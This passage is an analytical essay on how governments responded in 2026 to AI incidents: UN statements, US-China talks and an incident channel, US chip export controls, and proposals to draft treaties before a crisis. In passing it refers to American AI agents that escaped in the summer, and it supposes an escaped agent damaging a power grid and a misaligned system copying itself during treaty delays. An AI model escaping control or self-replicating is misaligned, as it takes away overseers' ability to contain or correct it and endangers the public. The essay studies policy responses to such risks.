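World leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly in the week before the Accord. Aguirre (2026) describes the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, a statement for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI. On 21 September a UN-backed scientific panel warned that existing safeguards were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face break-in. The same day 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of the technology. Trump rejected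 any international scheme to govern AI.

On 23 September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The Council gave the AI incidents prompt attention compared with COVID-19, on which it took months to pass a resolution, but a briefing does not oblige anyone to act.

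Aguirre welcomed the speeches but wanted every country to license AI companies, make them liable for harm and shut unsafe ones out of its market. A government can do all of this without a rival's agreement. If enough governments with large markets did so, companies might have to change their conduct worldwide. But a company could still build a dangerous system for its own use or for a government that wanted it.

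| Date in 2026 | Who acted | What they did | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | 22 countries | Declared that AI must stay under human control | None |
| 25 and 26 September | United States and China | Announced an AI dialogue and an incident channel | None |
| 29 September | US government and AI companies | Signed safety commitments | None |
| By mid-October | European Commission | Requested information from two companies | Yes, though lawyers dispute its reach |
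| 19 November | United States and China | Agreed that some AI safeguards were desirable | None |

Governments reacted within about three months, which is quick by diplomatic standards, but mostly in separate groups. Only one group, the EU, used legal powers, which its members had agreed on before anything went wrong.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two leading AI powers had made one notable promise before 2026. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not machines, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Yang notes that neither side has since gone back on it.

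American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, and the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical official texts. Both refer to the "next" exchange, which suggests talks had already begun, so the summer's incidents were probably not the only reason for the agreement.

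The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, but the Chinese text still called it AI.

Observers disagreed about how much the summit had achieved. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Analysts cited by CBS News also saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Yang is more critical of the incident channel. By several accounts, it is only an open line between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, with no standing body of technical experts.

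Even an open line could be useful. If an American company's AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese power grid, officials in Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick call could give them a reason not to retaliate. But a government that had ordered such an attack would also say it was an accident. The call would be far more convincing if Chinese engineers could examine the agent's records, which would require staff, agreed procedures and a willingness to reveal how the system worked.

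The governments had planned the next round of the dialogue for November. On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the first meeting would take place, and spokeswoman Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn (2026). It is unclear whether the November round took place.

Trump and Xi did meet that month, on 19 November, at a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. This account comes from BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

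The next day, Bessent described a more specific agreement about weapons, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. Only the second version would let a drone choose its own targets once a person had approved the operation. Neither government has explained how the pledge will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

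States give up little by making a pledge of this kind, since few generals want weapons that start a war on their own. The pledge also concerns how armed forces use AI, so it would not stop a company from building a system that its makers could not control.

### What each side refuses

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China's foreign ministry said that China also wants the United Nations to have a central role, Xinhua's Japanese service (2026) reported in September.

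China therefore sounds much more willing to cooperate, but nobody has yet tested how far it would go. Wilkinson and colleagues, writing for Chatham House in March 2026, argue that China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' inner workings or its training methods. They think the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home. Without inspections, neither country could be confident that the other was keeping a promise to stop.

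Trump and Xi may still be right to begin with easier subjects. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, said the two sides might start with farm trade, where results are easier to show, and build trust for harder matters such as AI and chips. Building trust this way takes time, which a fast AI takeoff might not allow.

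### Export controls on advanced chips

Companies train and run the most capable AI models on specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. The United States limits which of these chips China may buy, and in mid-November 2026 its Commerce Department extended the controls to computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* that the aim was to stop companies from using data centres in other countries to get around existing restrictions.

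The US rule on remote access to GPUs requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. It also adds licence requirements for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where American officials fear buyers may divert chips, though many sales to American-owned companies there are exempt. These details come from Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

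The US controls on chip exports differ from most of the export bans of 2020. Germany stopped mask exports because its own hospitals might run short, and it would have done so whoever the buyer was. The United States is withholding chips from particular countries, chiefly China, to preserve its lead. Scarcity explains much of the hoarding during the pandemic, but it is a weaker explanation for the chip controls.

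The American government also makes a safety argument. Bessent said America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. If a government believes its rival is careless, slowing the rival down may reduce the danger to everyone. But the agents that escaped in the summer were American, and a Chinese official could make the same argument about the United States.

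Chip controls could help or hinder a later agreement. As long as the most powerful systems need chips that few companies can make, governments can estimate who is able to build such systems, and licensing gives them more information. This would make a halt easier to check. But the controls encourage China to make its own chips, which the United States could neither withhold nor easily count. According to Bessent, Chinese companies have ordered few of the most advanced Nvidia chips they are allowed to buy because China is developing its own, though he thinks China is probably many years behind.

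American officials specified which companies, countries and data centres the chip rule covered, while Trump and Xi left their "minimum guardrails" undefined. This is some evidence that competition had the higher priority, though a government can write a rule for its own exporters more quickly than two rivals can negotiate an agreement.

Competition also extends to alliances. In November a reporter asked Mao Ning about an agreement on AI supply chains between the United States and nine other countries. She replied that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not form closed, exclusive circles around it, according to China News Service (2026).

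This suggests that a small warning shot, with no deaths and no obvious danger to either government, was not enough to change what the two countries wanted from AI. They might still cooperate in an emergency, as the United States and the Soviet Union did against smallpox while competing in nuclear weapons throughout the campaign.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues had largely expected this. They argue that binding agreement on advanced AI is nearly impossible under present conditions, even with better summits or clearer principles. Rapid progress may become possible only when a crisis makes the harm of inaction too great for governments and companies to ignore. Their examples include AI failures that freeze financial markets, autonomous weapons that cross a red line, and the loss of control over an AI system.

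In their account, a crisis draws sustained attention to a hidden risk, makes unusual measures seem legitimate, and briefly lets officials get past opponents who would normally block them. Then attention moves elsewhere and the affected interests recover their influence. The pandemic supports this last point, since governments are still negotiating the hardest part of the Pandemic Agreement more than three years after WHO declared the emergency over.

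Wilkinson and colleagues therefore want governments to do much of the work beforehand:

- draft treaties in separate parts, with agreed red lines, so that states can quickly adopt whichever parts fit the crisis;
- give public AI safety institutes a formal role in a crisis and the money to perform it;
- develop technical means to shut down or repair a dangerous model;
- set up private channels between governments and networks of experts;
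- arrange for companies to share what they know about failures.

The public institutes have far less money than the major private laboratories. In 2023 Britain promised its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than those laboratories spend in a week. An institute that depends on a company for access and information would struggle to contradict that company during an emergency.

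Drafting early has good precedent, since pre-Chernobyl guidelines help explain how governments finished two conventions in five months. The EU's response to the escaped agents also relied on an existing law.

However, even five months could be too long. If a takeoff lasted weeks, officials would have only that long to notice that a system was dangerous, agree on what it was doing, and choose, sign and carry out a treaty. Having a draft treaty ready would shorten only the negotiation. Many treaties also need national ratification before they take effect, and a misaligned system might use the delay to copy itself.

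This objection is much stronger against the treaties than against the other preparations. Governments can use a shutdown procedure or a private channel within hours if they have already tested it and agreed when to use it. Wilkinson and colleagues propose such trigger conditions for decisions within each country. Extending them to two rivals would be harder, because each would have to promise to switch off valuable systems on evidence that the other might dispute. A treaty draft is most useful after a serious but survivable accident, when frightened governments have months to act and a worse accident may follow.

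Drafting a treaty early also does not settle disagreements over what states will concede. A treaty to halt dangerous AI development would need inspections, which China resists, and limits on companies, which the United States resists. Negotiators could write those clauses now and leave the choice between them open, much as governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement without its annex on sharing pathogens and vaccines. If a severe enough shock made both governments accept terms they refuse today, a finished text would save time. But the drafters would have to guess what kind of accident to prepare for, and the plans governments made after SARS fitted COVID-19 poorly.
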